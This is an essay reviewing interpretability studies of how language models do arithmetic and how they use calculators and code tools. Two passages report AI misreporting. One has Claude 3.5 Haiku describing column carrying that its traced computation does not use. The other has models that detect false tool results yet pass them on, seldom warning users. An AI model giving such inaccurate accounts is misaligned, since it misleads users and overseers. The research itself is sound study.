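Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, and a block of neurons, which then processes each token separately. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to find which of these parts matter for arithmetic in four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B. For example, they could record the model's activations on "21 + 17 =". They would then run it on "226 − 68 =", replace the activation of one head or neuron block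 with the recorded one, and measure how far the probabilities moved from 158 towards 38. A large shift means the answer depends on that part.

The experiment used 100 problems for each of the four basic operations. Only a few attention heads mattered, and they copied the numbers and the operator to the last token, the equals sign. Neuron blocks in the middle and later layers then raised the probability of the right answer.

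To check that these parts form the circuit, the researchers replaced all other activations with averages over many problems, which removes any information about the particular sum. They then measured the circuit's faithfulness on a scale from 0, for a model with every part averaged, to 1, for the untouched model. Suppose the right answer scores 0.2 with everything averaged, 1 in the full model and 0.97 when only the circuit is working. Faithfulness is then (0.97 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2), or about 0.96, which was the average they found for Llama 3 8B. This measure is based on how strongly the model favours the right answer, not how often it gives it. The circuit is also a better guide to the model's successes than to its failures, because the researchers used only problems it had solved.

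### Readable is not the same as used

Probes are easier to use than patching because they don't change the network. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and outputs yes if the result is positive. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained such probes on Llama 3 8B Instruct. By layer 19 of 32, the probes could read the carries in three-digit sums almost perfectly, and they could read the total at about the same depth. The right answer became the model's top prediction only between layers 23 and 31.

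This order suggests that the model calculates the answer rather than recalling it. But Yan changed nothing inside the network, so the probes don't show whether later layers use the carries. A carry out of the units column depends only on whether two digits add up to 10 or more, and a probe may be able to compute that from any activations that contain both digits.

*The Shape of Addition* reports that Qwen3-4B sometimes wrote a wrong digit when adding three ten-digit numbers, even though a probe could read the correct digit from its activations. Another probe could read the wrong digit that the model was about to write. The researchers recovered many of the right answers by checking whether the model's digit agreed with the column's own total and the estimated carry, both read by probes.

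A network's representations of numbers can also have a repeating pattern even when a probe can't read last digits from them. In many networks, the pattern repeats every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, which looks like knowledge of last digits. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found the same repetition in simple counts of how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a stronger ten-number pattern than a transformer trained on the same text, but a probe could read last digits from the LSTM no better than chance.

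Beckmann and Queloz discuss a sceptic's argument that a well-informed classifier could recover jet streams from a climate model even if none of the model's variables stands for a jet stream. Nobody would say that such a model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz therefore look for quantities that play a causal role, meaning that changing them changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. The carries that Dalton found in Olmo did not reliably pass this test. Barman and colleagues found that making the last digit of a sum readable did not enable a model to add much longer numbers.

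### A network that memorises, then rotates

The most complete explanation so far is of a very small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like hours on a clock, so 70 + 60 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The network trained on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible sums, going through that set 40,000 times.

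The model soon answered all the training sums correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

#### One sum on the clock

Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method from its weights. The network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds numbers by adding their angles. If 113 steps make a full turn, each step is about 3.19 degrees, so 70 is at 223.0 degrees and 60 is at 191.2. The angles add up to 414.2 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 54.2 degrees, the position of 17.

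The network does this with sines and cosines, using identities such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

It then takes the cosine of the difference between the total angle and the angle of each possible answer. The cosine is 1 if the angles match and smaller otherwise.

On this one circle, 18 would score almost as high as 17, with a cosine of 0.998. The network separates them better by using five circles, on which each step is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. The correct answer, 17, scores 1 on all five, while 18 scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. If the circles count equally, 17 gets a total of 5 and 18 gets about −2.

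#### Separating memory from method

Removing the five frequencies that correspond to these circles reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

This let them follow the two methods separately during training. They tracked how far the rotation had developed by testing the network with only the five frequencies, and how much it relied on memory by testing it on the training sums with those frequencies removed. The rotation developed gradually while accuracy on unseen sums was still low. That accuracy jumped later, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers.

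So for part of its training, the network already had much of a general method that tests of its answers would have missed. This is strong evidence that memorized answers and a general method can be physically separate in a network, so that one can be removed while the other keeps working.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, describes grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, which differ in efficiency under weight decay. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising when it is trained further on far fewer examples. This is a reason to be cautious about fine-tuning on a handful of corrected sums, although a large language model may not behave like a one-layer network.

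The modular network also has an easier task than a language model. Each of its 113 numbers is a single token, so it never has to line up digits or carry, and it can't be tested on longer numbers.

### Heuristics or rotation in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from general text, and two studies of nearly the same models describe the result differently.

Nikankin and colleagues examined single neurons in the circuit and found that about 200 in each of the middle and later layers were enough for each operation. Most responded to a recognisable pattern, such as an even first number or a result in a certain range, and many directly raised the probability of answers that fit. One neuron is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, which leaves 31 possible answers for 226 − 68. A neuron for results ending in 8 would reduce these to 158, 168 and 178, and one for results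 between 140 and 165 would leave only 158. The researchers call this method a "bag of heuristics".

The researchers sorted 91 per cent of the important neurons into types and then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, on problems that fit the type, and by less on other problems. The model still got most of the matching problems right, which makes sense if many neurons contribute to each answer. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers switched off neurons of several types that matched a particular problem. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

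On average, the problems Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons than the problems it got right, so a shortage of these neurons did not cause the errors. Together, though, the neurons supported the right answer slightly less on the problems it got wrong.

The researchers also examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training and found no sign that its method changed. The heuristics built up gradually, and the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic already depended on them.

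#### The helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent each number by its position on a line and on four circles, where the position repeats every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. They call this shape a generalised helix because a line combined with a circle makes a helix.

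The sum of 36 and 59 can be worked out this way, starting with the circle of ten, where each step is 36 degrees. There, 36 is at 216 degrees, the position of 6, and 59 is at 324 degrees, the position of 9. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 5. On the circle of a hundred, each step is 3.6 degrees, and 129.6 + 212.4 = 342 degrees, the position of 95. A slightly inaccurate reading of this circle might give 94 or 96, but the position on the circle of ten means the answer must end in 5.

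To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in the closest fit on the helix instead of the model's actual activations for a number. This restored the right answer almost as well as the actual activations did, scoring 7.21 compared with 8.34. A polynomial curve with the same number of terms scored only 3.09. They also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers to the equals sign. Neuron blocks in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer.

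The evidence is strong for how the model represents the numbers and their sum, but weaker for the rotation, because the researchers could not isolate the step that combines the angles. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. The researchers accept that rotation may be one of several methods that a model uses together.

#### How far the accounts disagree

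| | Bag of heuristics | Helix |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers examined | Single neurons | The geometry of whole sets of activations |
| How 36 + 59 becomes 95 | Many partial rules each support 95 | The angles of 36 and 59 combine into the angle of 95 |
| Main test | Switch off the neurons that match a problem | Replace a number's activations with the fitted helix |
| Main weakness | People chose the categories of heuristic | The combining step is missing |

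The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 counts as a heuristic in one account and as a detector for a position on a circle of the ten last digits in the other. In GPT-J, the activity of the most important neurons does rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The two studies still differ on how systematic the whole process is. An exact rotation would work for every pair of numbers, but GPT-J got almost a fifth of these two-digit sums wrong, so any rotation it performs must be imprecise. Both studies used only numbers that fit into one token, so neither shows how these models add longer numbers. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with single-digit tokens may work differently.

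### 36 + 59 in Claude

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, also combines rough and exact information. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the model by building a substitute network that approximates it with 30 million features, units that often have a recognisable meaning. They traced how these features affect one another, then tested the main connections by changing activations in the real model.

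For 36 + 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another group determines from the last digits, 6 and 9, that the sum ends in 5. The model combines the two to get 95. Like many people, it has memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but it doesn't go through the columns in order.

This method can produce what looks like a carrying error. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the answer is right only if the rough estimate is within five of the true sum. An estimate of 88 would lead to 85, the same answer a pupil gets by forgetting to carry. An apparently dropped carry is therefore weak evidence that the model was carrying.

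When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But when they traced how it produced 95 in that conversation, they found the same rough and exact paths as before. They think the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do addition separately, through training on the right outputs. Claude gave its description after answering, whereas a model that writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" before answering can use those words as input.

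The 6 + 9 feature is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. For example, volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and the model can predict that year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature, and uses it for more than answering typed sums.

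The researchers say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that even a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person hours to analyse.

### One adder for months, stories and code

Two studies from 2026 found more sharing of this kind in Llama models. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle and could move six places round it, much as the modular network does.

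The researchers showed this by copying activations between tasks. When they copied the internal result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied the result of the August question into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14 and never named a month. They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons. The model also uses these neurons for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Goodfire, an interpretability company that took part in the research, calls this reuse efficient and elegant.

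The circle of months is therefore another readable structure that the calculation doesn't use. A probe can find it at the word "August", but not at the point where the model adds the numbers. The circles the researchers found there suit decimal numbers, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A circle with a period of 20 could also explain why Qwen3.5-2B's wrong products usually got the parity of the tens digit right, although Bolton and colleagues did not look inside that model.

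Sometimes the copied activations produced 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds when it works with months, because the totals are always small. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. The mechanism therefore works for the small totals that months produce but becomes ambiguous outside that range.

The study also found errors that had little to do with addition. When the model answered a question about months wrongly, copying its activations from that question into a sum still gave the correct total in 63 per cent of trials. It could add twenty to October, the tenth month, to get 30, but failed to convert 30 into June. More practice with sums would probably not correct this kind of mistake.

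In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether models use the same heuristic neurons for bare sums, word problems and Python code. In three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they found a small set used for all three formats. The overlap was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons in each layer, while less important neurons were more specific to one format.

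They then took problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions. They conclude that the formats share a circuit and that the model fails when this circuit is in the wrong state. But the successful run had already worked out the answer, and they copied activations in the later layers, so they may have transferred a finished answer. Sandoval's repair of the decimal error had the same weakness. The experiment is strong evidence that the formats share the last stages of the process, but weaker evidence that they share the calculation. Either kind of sharing could explain why the false rules that Chen and colleagues taught with bare sums also affected word problems.

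### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning could build new mechanisms or make better use of existing ones. Earlier studies mostly found that it strengthened existing circuits. But Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that those studies often used tasks the models could already do well. They instead chose tasks with low initial accuracy, including addition and subtraction with numbers up to 500, number sequences and least common multiples. They fine-tuned three open models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters and compared the circuits at several stages.

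The researchers describe a circuit as a set of nodes, such as attention heads and neuron blocks, connected by edges through which one node affects another. During fine-tuning, the edges changed two to three times as much as the nodes, mainly in the middle layers. They conclude that the edges reorganise into a new circuit.

"New" may be too strong. Each circuit includes only the highest-scoring 5 per cent of edges, so a small change in score can move an edge in or out. A neuron block can also stay in the circuit while its neurons compute something different. The results fit a rewiring of existing parts, but they don't show what the rewired circuit computes. The circuits' high faithfulness doesn't show this either, because they were also faithful before training, when the models got most answers wrong.

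In another experiment, they found evidence of circuit reuse. They could approximate the circuit for two-step problems, such as (61 − 45) × 45, by combining the circuit for addition and subtraction with the one for multiplication and division.

In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) strengthened parts of a model that already favoured correct reasoning. For each problem, they collected a correct and an incorrect solution from the same model and looked for the word that made the incorrect one go wrong. In one example, a school year has 67 pupils, of whom 38 are girls. Gemma 2 9B correctly worked out that 29 are boys, wrote that 6 girls were absent, and continued with "but". It went on to the right answer if the next word was "the" and to a wrong one if it was "no".

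The researchers searched for a small set of attention heads and neurons whose output, when doubled, made the better word more likely, then trained only those parts. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of school word problems generated from 100 templates, accuracy rose by up to 11.4 per cent. The smallest update modified 1.59 per cent of the components, and scores on tests of other abilities hardly changed.

The improvement is almost by design a better use of mechanisms the model already had, because the method needs a correct solution that the model has produced itself. In the example, the model subtracted correctly and then lost track of the story, so its mistake was not in the arithmetic. The test problems came from the same templates as the training problems, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of problem.

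The comparisons suggest that fine-tuning strengthens or reconnects existing parts of a model more than it creates new ones. This can still be a real improvement, as it may have been when Yuchi and colleagues trained models to compare numbers. But the fine-tuned model still has the limits of those parts. If an adder can't distinguish 14 from 114, using it more often won't fix that. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture rather than adjustments to a finished model, though they tested no repairs.

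Neither circuit comparison tested numbers beyond the range used in training. A stronger experiment would find the circuit a fine-tuned model uses within that range, then give the model longer numbers and check whether the same circuit still works and which part fails first.

### Degrees of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels. Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing, as when one feature responds both to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. State-of-the-world understanding connects things through facts, such as the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule, as when the modular network came to compute sums by rotation instead of recalling memorised ones.

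Arithmetic only partly fits this scheme. Llama uses the same number for "8" and "August", which looks like conceptual understanding. But 6 + 9 = 15 would be true however the world was, so it is hard to group with facts about bridges. Even the modular network falls short of what Skemp wanted from pupils, because nothing in it corresponds to a reason why the rule works.

The scheme is still useful because it grades mechanisms rather than whole models. Heuristics rank below all three grades. A model that mixes them with better mechanisms is harder to trust, because you can't tell from a correct answer which mechanism the model will use on the next problem.

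One could object that this ranks heuristics too low, because skill may consist of nothing more than many overlapping heuristics. People who are good at mental arithmetic also mix remembered facts with estimates and shortcuts, and we still say they can add. Othello-GPT, a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, lends the objection some support because it may both understand the game and rely on heuristics. Beckmann and Queloz treat it as a case of understanding because it keeps an internal representation of the board. Nikankin and colleagues cite other work which found that it predicts legal moves using many heuristics.

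Nikankin and colleagues reply that heuristics are enough for a board game, but that no heuristic is likely to hold for all possible results in arithmetic. An Othello board has only 64 squares, while numbers can be any length, so the objection is most convincing for small numbers. If overlapping rules made a model always right up to 999, it would be odd to deny that it had a skill. For longer numbers, a person can use the same hundred digit sums and carrying rule in every new column. A model with a bag of heuristics can do something similar only if it can apply them repeatedly and keep track of the results, for example by writing down one column at a time.

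## Models with calculators and code

A calculator doesn't make carrying errors, but it only evaluates the expression it receives. The model has to do the other steps of a tool call itself, and most of them require some knowledge of arithmetic.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a shop buys 238 eggs and then has 605, and someone asks how many it had before. The answer is 605 − 238 = 367.

| Step | On this problem | What it takes | Done by |
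|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the need | Treat the subtraction as too risky to do mentally | Knowing how reliable one's own answers are | Model |
| Choose the operation | Subtract, because the 605 eggs include the 238 | Knowing what subtraction is for | Model |
| Write the expression | 605 − 238, with the right digits in the right order | Notation and accurate copying | Model |
| Compute | 367 | Working in columns and borrowing | Calculator |
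| Receive the result | 367 is less than 605 and close to 600 − 240 | A rough idea of the answer | Model |
| Use it | "The shop had 367 eggs" | Copying, and relating the number to the question | Model |

A model that associates "buys" with addition may send the calculator 605 + 238 instead. The calculator returns 843, which is the correct sum but the wrong number of eggs. A pupil could catch the mistake by noticing that the shop can't have had more eggs before buying some than it had afterward. The pupil would only need to understand what the numbers stand for, not how to carry or borrow.

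Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) note in *Tools Fail* that most errors with an exact tool come from what the model sends to it. An expression in the wrong format, such as 15 x 58 with the letter x as the multiplication sign, usually produces an error message, and the model can try again. A valid expression such as 605 + 238 produces no error message, even if it is the wrong calculation for the problem.

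On word problems, choosing the right calculation can matter more than computing it. In *The Bicameral Model*, Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, to write calculator calls into its text. It then got 99.98 per cent of bare calculations right, but scored only 49 per cent on the school word problems of GSM8K, about the same as the original model's 50 per cent without a calculator. The researchers infer that arithmetic isn't what limits the model on these problems. When they rewrote the problems with decimal quantities and workplace settings, the calculator raised the score from 13 to 32 per cent, but most answers were still wrong.

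The later steps can fail too, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro miscopied the results of its own code.

### Taking the calculator away

The simplest way to find out how much a system depends on its calculator is to remove it. Flamant and colleagues did this with an unusual design that links two copies of the same small model. The primary copy reads the question and writes the answer, while the auxiliary copy can call a calculator. The two exchange no text. At every token, a small trained interface reads one model's internal state, translates it and mixes it into the other's:

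new state = (1 − σ) × own state + σ × translated signal.

The interface sets a weight σ between 0 and 1 for the signal one model receives from the other. At 0 the signal has no effect, and at 1 it replaces the receiving model's state. To multiply 564 by 848, the auxiliary model writes a tool call and receives 478,272. The primary model then has to write this number, which never appeared in its text input.

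| Set-up | Bare arithmetic (% right) | School word problems | Rewritten with decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary model alone | 37.7 | 50.0 | 13.4 |
| Linked pair with calculator | 95.7 | 36.2 | 15.0 |
| The same pair, calculator removed | 29.2 | 27.1 | 4.6 |
| Pair trained without a calculator | 46.2 | 35.0 | 7.1 |

Without the calculator, the pair did worse than the primary model had done by itself. The interface probably kept mixing in signals from the other model, which no longer had a result to send. Training with the calculator can't have weakened the primary model's own arithmetic, because Flamant and colleagues froze the weights of both models and trained only the interface. Switching off the interface as well should bring the primary model back to 37.7 per cent.

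With extra training but no calculator, one pair scored 8.5 points above the primary alone. The pair that had a calculator scored 58 points above it. So most of the improvement came from the calculator, and the primary's own method of adding and multiplying did not change.

The same test would be harder to interpret in a model whose weights have changed. A lower score after training could mean that training had damaged the model's ability to do arithmetic without a tool, or only that the model now tends to write a tool call and wait for the result.

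### Calls that help and calls that hurt

A model with access to a calculator must still decide when to use it. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same problems without a tool, with a compulsory tool call, and with the choice left to the model. For arithmetic, they define a model as needing the tool on a problem if it gets the answer wrong without it. They score each answer 1 or 0 and define the benefit of a call as the score with the tool minus the score without it. The benefit is therefore 1 if the call turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise.

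The three sets of problems were GSM-Hard, which consists of school word problems with very large numbers in place of the original ones; products of two to seven numbers of up to four digits each; and squares of numbers with 4 to 40 digits. The table gives the percentage of right answers without the calculator and when the model had to call it.

| Model | GSM-Hard | Products | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
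| GPT-5.5 | 72 → 75 | 99 → 100 | 81 → 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66 → 64 | 90 → 100 | 11 → 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59 → 55 | 42 → 100 | 1 → 100 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 52 → 28 | 31 → 29 | 0 → 66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18 → 2 | 17 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

When the problem was only to square a number, the calculator nearly always worked as a developer would hope. On the word problems, it lowered the scores of six of the seven models, even though the numbers were large enough to make arithmetic difficult without a calculator. One possible reason is that the model had to call the calculator before writing its answer. For the problem about Janet's eggs, it would have to write (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 before working through the story.

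Llama 3.2 3B did worst. On GSM-Hard, the calculator corrected 10 of its wrong answers and made 219 of its right answers wrong. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how the model uses the tool, since the calculator is exact. I do not take this as evidence about Llama's arithmetic.

A model that gets all of a thousand squaring problems wrong with a working calculator is probably failing to send the expression or copy the result in the required form. Such failures can depend on small details of the set-up. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), a comparison of training methods, a Gemma 3 model never called the calculator when given the instructions written for Qwen3 models, so the researchers had to write new ones.

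When the models could choose whether to use the calculator, they often chose badly. Gemma 3 27B used it on 94 per cent of the GSM-Hard problems, although it would have helped on only 8 per cent. GPT-5.5 used it on 66 per cent of the products and needed it on about 1 per cent. On bare products, needless calls almost never caused errors in the models that handled the calculator well, but forcing Llama to use it turned 166 right answers into wrong ones. On word problems, calls also made some of Gemma's right answers wrong. On the squares, Mistral made no call on 305 of the 656 problems where the calculator would have helped, and made 204 calls that didn't help.

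Wu and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal state whether it would fail without help. For most of the open models, these predictions were more accurate than the model's own statement about whether it needed help. But a model that needs a calculator may not be able to use one. Letting the classifier decide when to use the calculator raised Llama's score on GSM-Hard from 2 to 10 per cent, still below the 18 per cent it got with no calculator. It lowered Mistral's score from 51 to 43 per cent.

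Code can also weaken the reasoning behind a correct answer. *From Proof to Program* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8 per cent of a set of mathematics problems and GPT-5 on 73.7 per cent. The researchers selected solutions with correct final answers but suspect reasoning, and blamed the use of code in over half of them. One warning sign was a phrase such as "one numerically finds" in place of an argument. Because the selected solutions already looked faulty, that share doesn't show how common the problem is overall.

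### When the calculator is wrong

Researchers can test whether a model checks its calculator by secretly changing the results. A person would notice some false results without redoing the calculation, using heuristics that are too weak to produce the answer. For example, if a calculator gives 550 for 367 + 238, the last digit is wrong, because 7 + 8 is 15, so the sum must end in 5.

In 2024, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models of the time a calculator that returned false results. The problems combined three whole numbers, as in 9 × (20 + 7), and the false results had a changed digit, extra or missing digits, or the wrong sign. The models often copied the false result and made up a justification for it. Their accuracy was up to 47 percentage points lower than with no calculator. Warning them that the tool could be wrong raised accuracy considerably, from 46 to 81 per cent for GPT-3.5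 when it wrote out its reasoning. The models were better at rejecting false results on problems they could solve themselves, and much worse when the correct answer was above a million.

Newer models make the same mistake. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 300 calculations and a code interpreter. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the interpreter's output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half the problems. With a factor of 1.1, 605 becomes 665.5 or 550, or the negative of either.

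| Model | Right without the tool (%) | Adopted the false result (%) | Adopted it on problems solved without the tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 93.6 | 60.4 | 60.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.1 | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 91.1 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 93.0 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Average of all 14 | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

All five models in the table could do more than 90% of the calculations themselves, yet one accepted false results twelve times as often as another. Being able to do the arithmetic is therefore not enough to keep a model from accepting false results, though it does seem to help a little. By a rough calculation from the averages, the models accepted nearly half of the false results on problems they couldn't solve and a third on problems they could.

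Many models detected that something was wrong. Two Qwen3 models that show their full reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 and 96 per cent of the runs in which they gave the interpreter's false result. In most of these runs, they had also written the correct value before answering. Across the experiments with code and with web search, only 4.2 per cent of the answers that contained false content included a warning to the user.

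Deferring to the interpreter is usually sensible. Suppose a calculator is right 99.99 per cent of the time and a model 90 per cent. If they disagree, the odds are about 1,100 to 1 that the model is wrong. But this reasoning only covers errors that the model might plausibly have made. A model that can do the calculation is very unlikely to be wrong by a factor of 50, yet when Yang and colleagues changed the tool's results by factors of 2 to 101, the models still adopted 24.5 per cent of them.

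In one test, six models adopted a false number in 40.2 per cent of cases when it came from their own tool call and 1.8 per cent when the user supplied it. Trust in tools may not fully explain the gap, because the two conditions differed in other ways, including whether the model had a tool at all. But the models could evidently resist most of the false numbers in at least one setting. Telling them to verify conflicting results lowered adoption from 40.2 to 30.4 per cent without reducing accuracy when the interpreter was working properly.

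In a smaller experiment, *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) changed a single tool result in each of 31 fairly easy problems. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 100 to 72.4 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5's from 100 to 81.5. When the models had to review their work before submitting it, both returned to 100 per cent. In one case, the tool gave 88/5 for 2*x*² − 2 at *x* = 3. Sonnet worked out that the answer should be 16, repeated the call and got 16. An optional checking tool helped much less, because the models seldom used it.

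Part of this recovery came from the design of the test. The fault occurred only once, so in 11 of 55 trials the model got the correct value by repeating the call. This would not have worked if the calculator had stayed broken. The problems were also easy enough to solve without a calculator, as Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi acknowledge, but developers add calculators mainly for harder problems.

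Models can also trust their tools too little. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined more than 32,000 cases in which models used tools on mathematics problems. In 40 to 60 per cent of the wrong solutions, the model's reasoning contradicted the tool's output, and in over half of these conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. This is compatible with the finding that models trust tools too much, since a model that can't judge which source is more reliable will make both mistakes.

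### Tools that compute and tools that store

Levesque let the person in the Summation Room use paper but not a calculator, because paper only stores digits. A model's tools can also differ in whether they only store digits or do the arithmetic.

| Tool | What the model does for 367 + 238 | Where the carrying happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memory that returns stored digits | Asks for the 7 and the 8, adds them, writes 5, keeps the carry, moves left | In the model |
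| Calculator | Sends 367 + 238 | In the calculator |
| Code interpreter, one-line program | Sends the same sum as code | In the interpreter |
| Code interpreter, program for column addition | Writes out the rule for carrying as code | In the interpreter, by a rule the model wrote |

The last row is a mixed case. A model that writes a correct program for column addition has produced a general procedure, even if it couldn't carry it out reliably by itself. But it may have copied a program that is common in its training data.

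*To Infinity and Beyond*, an October 2025 study by Apple researchers, tested a tool of the first kind. The researchers worked mainly with state space models, such as Mamba, whose memory has a fixed size. They prove that such a model can't solve problems whose number of possible answers keeps growing with length, however many steps it writes. For example, a memory of 100 bits has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ different states, and what the model writes after reading the question depends only on which state the memory is in. Two 31-digit numbers have about 1.8 × 10³¹ possible totals, so the memory has too few states to represent each total differently. A real model has far more memory, but it reaches the same limit when the numbers are long enough.

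The tool gets round this limit by letting the model go back to the text. The model can create a pointer, move it one token left or right, and read the token there. The tool doesn't add, compare or carry. The researchers trained the models on complete records of column addition with numbers of up to five digits, including every pointer movement. Mamba then added 1,000-digit numbers without error, getting every step right as well as the total. After training to multiply numbers of up to ten digits by one- or two-digit numbers, it also made no errors when the longer number had 1,000 digits.

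Here the model must have learned to carry, because the memory tool computes nothing. The tool let the model handle one digit at a time. To use a calculator, Mamba would have to copy both numbers into a single command, which may be hard for a model with a fixed-size memory when the numbers are long. When the researchers allowed only one tool call per problem, the model had little or no success beyond the trained lengths.

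The benefit didn't extend to transformers, which trained on the same records but failed on much longer problems. In multiplication by a single digit, one transformer, Pythia, went from ten digits to only twenty, with 79 per cent accuracy. The successful models had also trained from scratch on one task, with a perfect demonstration of every step, so, like the controllers in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, they are weak evidence about language models.

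These results complicate the removal test. Mamba fails on long sums without its memory tool, but most people would also fail without paper. How to interpret the failure depends on whether the tool supplied the method or only stored the digits.

### The calculator as part of the system

Some philosophers would object to testing the model without its tools. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that parts of the environment can belong to a person's thinking. Their best-known example, which *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) retells, compares Inga, who remembers things in the ordinary way, with Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes things in a notebook he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of Otto's memory because it does for him what memory does for Inga. The philosopher Brie Gertler reads their argument as also covering a calculator, provided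 that someone always carries it and uses it consistently.

Applied to language models, the argument is that it shouldn't matter where the adder is located. When Rivadeneira Quintero's AI agent wrote an adder directly into a model's weights, the model could add thirty-digit numbers without having learned anything from examples. Most people would say that this model can add. If the same adder ran on a separate chip and the model used it just as reliably, it would be odd to say that the model had lost the ability. The boundary around the weights reflects how engineers store files and has no obvious connection with arithmetic.

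The way people use calculators supports this view. An engineer who designs bridges with a calculator and a spreadsheet is competent at calculating loads. We judge the engineer by whether the calculations are right and whether the engineer knows which ones to do, and we don't require long division by hand. A model that reliably sends the right expression to a calculator does the part of the job that employers still pay people for, which is choosing the calculation.

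#### How closely the parts must fit together

Clark and Chalmers don't count every tool as part of the mind. According to *Memory in the Loop* (2026), which applies their criteria to language models, Otto's notebook qualifies because it is a constant in his life, its contents are easily accessible, and he automatically accepts what it says. Pritchard, English and Ravenscroft, in *Extended Cognition, Assistive Technology and Education*, similarly require a student to use a device as fluently and spontaneously as their own abilities. *The Library Theorem* (2026) treats a model with an external store as a different cognitive system from the model alone, but only if the model consults the store.

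Many of the systems in the experiments don't meet these standards. Mistral didn't use its calculator on nearly half of the squares where it would have helped, and Llama did worse with a calculator than without one. The small model that Flamant and colleagues trained to write tool calls is a much better candidate, since it was 99.98 per cent accurate on bare arithmetic.

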